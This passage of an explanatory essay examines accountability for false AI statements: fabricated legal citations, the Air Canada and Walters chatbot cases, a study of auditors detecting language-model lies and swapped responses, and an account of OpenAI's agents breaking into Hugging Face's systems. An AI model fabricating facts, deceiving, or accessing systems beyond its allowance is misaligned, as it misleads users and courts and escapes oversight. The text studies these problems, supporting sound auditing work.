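Some false alarms came from gaps in the free database that the agents searched. It had no match for 132 of the genuine citations in the test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as fake. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding. Commercial databases are more complete, but Liu and colleagues report that a single search can cost as much as $100. People without lawyers are the least able to pay this. Searches are cheap in some places, such as Canada, which has a free database of judgments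 from all its courts, with nearly complete coverage since 2001.

It can also be hard to establish whether AI was responsible for an error. In a New Jersey case reported by Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, the judge and the defence spotted wrong citations in a brief. After months of conflicting statements and a hearing, the judge concluded that nobody had used generative AI on the brief, which a paralegal had been drafting.

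The lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it whatever the cause, but someone judging an AI system needs to know which system made the statement, and courts often don't find out. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database, of which 466 listed the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

The penalties also fall on the people who relied on the AI, so they affect developers only indirectly. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of fabricated or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gives opponents and judges more to check.

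### The company answers for its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt over its chatbot's advice about bereavement fares. Moffatt had a screenshot of the advice, so the tribunal could see what the chatbot had told him. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot provided. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

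Linking to the correct policy didn't excuse the airline either. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't. On this view, publishing the truth elsewhere doesn't make a company's false statement acceptable.

The legal test was still narrower than the standard Evans and colleagues propose. Moffatt had to show he reasonably relied on the chatbot and lost money as a result. Someone who received the same false advice but never travelled would have had nothing to claim, although the statement was just as negligent. The decision compensated one customer and, as a small-claims ruling, doesn't bind other courts.

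Whether a user believes a false AI statement can affect liability, as in a later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, which was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist hadn't believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users about errors. The court also found that Walters hadn't shown negligence. OpenAI's warnings helped its defence, although a link to the right policy hadn't helped Air Canada. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because Walters was suing for defamation over a statement made to someone else.

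The tribunal that decided Moffatt's case now also receives AI falsehoods from the people who appear before it. Charlotin lists an April 2026 dispute, *Margolles v. The Owners*, in which someone without a lawyer cited an invented case and the tribunal ignored the argument.

### What auditors need to see

A screenshot was enough to judge one statement, but an auditor needs much more to determine whether a system lies in general. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far access, data and compute can replace one another. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied the networks' access to a model's inner workings, the number of examples they had, and their size.

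In one test, the auditors had to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows the average chance that an auditor rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. Guessing would give 50%. A hidden layer is one stage of a model's internal calculations, and the auditors saw the layer closest to the output.

| Example conversations | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
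|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 73% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 98% |

On average, auditors with 100 examples and a little internal access did slightly better than those with 3,000 examples and no access. Access to more layers added almost nothing, so a company might satisfy an auditor by revealing one layer instead of the whole model. Larger auditors did only slightly better.

These scores came from lies of the same kind as the training examples, in which the researchers had instructed the models to deceive. On new kinds of lies, auditors with all the examples and every layer averaged 67%, down from 99%. Some auditors did no better than chance on lies in which a model gave a wrong answer under pressure from a harmful request. Training on more examples often made results on new lies slightly worse, possibly because the auditors had learnt details specific to the old ones. The training examples also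 came with labels showing which replies were lies, and an auditor of a real product may have no such labels.

Internal access can also help auditors detect cheating by the company. Evans and colleagues ask how anyone can tell whether the system a developer submitted for certification is the one the public uses. Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers, not language models, to test a related trick, in which a developer reports a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. Auditors who saw only the final answers did no better than chance at detecting the switch, however many examples they had, while those who saw the internal calculations could often detect it.

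The third task was to measure whether a classifier treats two groups differently, and here additional queries and larger auditors helped more than internal access. Measuring how often a chatbot misleads people is probably closer to this task, because the evidence is in the chatbot's answers. If so, an auditor would gain more from a large random sample of conversations, with reliable ground truth for them, than from access to the model's internals.

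### Who may check today

Anyone can question a public chatbot and publish the results, as the broadcasters did. Evans and colleagues compare such testers to consumer protection bodies, which can find failures and bring them to an adjudicator. But outsiders can't draw a random sample of real conversations unless the company or its users provide them.

Recent laws give outsiders only limited help. Goyal and colleagues list several that require audits or related assessments, including a New York City law on automated hiring tools and a California law of September 2026 on children's safety with companion chatbots. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, requires them to report only "critical safety incidents". It defines these narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk, so wrong advice about an air fare would not qualify. A bill introduced in Congress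 in July 2026 would require audits of the leading AI companies.

Some companies have also turned to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with extensive access. They would be well placed to examine real conversations, but their agreement with the company determines whether they may do so and whether they may publish what they find. Goyal and colleagues contrast them with a larger group of outside auditors who would have more independence but less access.

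An investigation in August 2026 shows how restrictive the terms can be. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. An auditor looking into ordinary wrong answers can't count on getting more access than these researchers got after a serious break-in.

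### Capturing the evaluator

Anyone who can penalise false statements can also penalise true ones. Evans and colleagues worry that a government might appoint sympathetic evaluators, whose early verdicts would become precedents. If the evaluators also relied on AI systems that they had certified as truthful, the original bias could outlast the people who introduced it. Businesses also have motives to influence verdicts. In the 1950s, for example, tobacco companies would have wanted the statement that smoking causes cancer classed as false.

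One proposed safeguard is to let AI systems express almost any view with a suitable caveat. A system could say that the official evaluators would probably consider its next claim false, and then make the claim. Evans and colleagues would see it as a warning sign if an opinion were banned regardless of caveats. They also want verdicts to depend on evidence instead of precedent, so that new evidence can overturn them.

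Another safeguard is to have several evaluators. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10% chance of being under someone's control. The chance that at least one is controlled is 41%, but the chance that a majority are is only 0.9%. Having more evaluators therefore helps if a verdict needs a majority, but makes things worse if any one of them can ban a statement, or if a company can choose which one certifies its system. The calculation fails if one government can put pressure on all five.

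Evans and colleagues also suggest decentralised evaluation, perhaps modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Prediction markets work best when bets can be settled soon. They can estimate whether a company will publish its accounts on Friday more easily than they can explain why one group earns less than another, and political pressure is likely to be strongest on questions like the second. A large group of volunteers can also share a political bias even if nobody has taken control of it.

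Rules can favour some companies even if the verdicts are fair. If certification is expensive, large developers may lobby to keep it that way because the expense holds back smaller rivals. Evans and colleagues suggest that competing private evaluators could keep costs down while a government sets the minimum standard. But evaluators who compete for developers' business may be tempted to judge them leniently.

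Outsiders could test an evaluator for political bias by submitting pairs of claims that have equally strong evidence but favour opposite parties. Consistently rejecting the claims that favour one party would suggest bias, though people may disagree about which pairs have equally strong evidence. Testing would be easier if the evaluator's verdicts and reasons were public.
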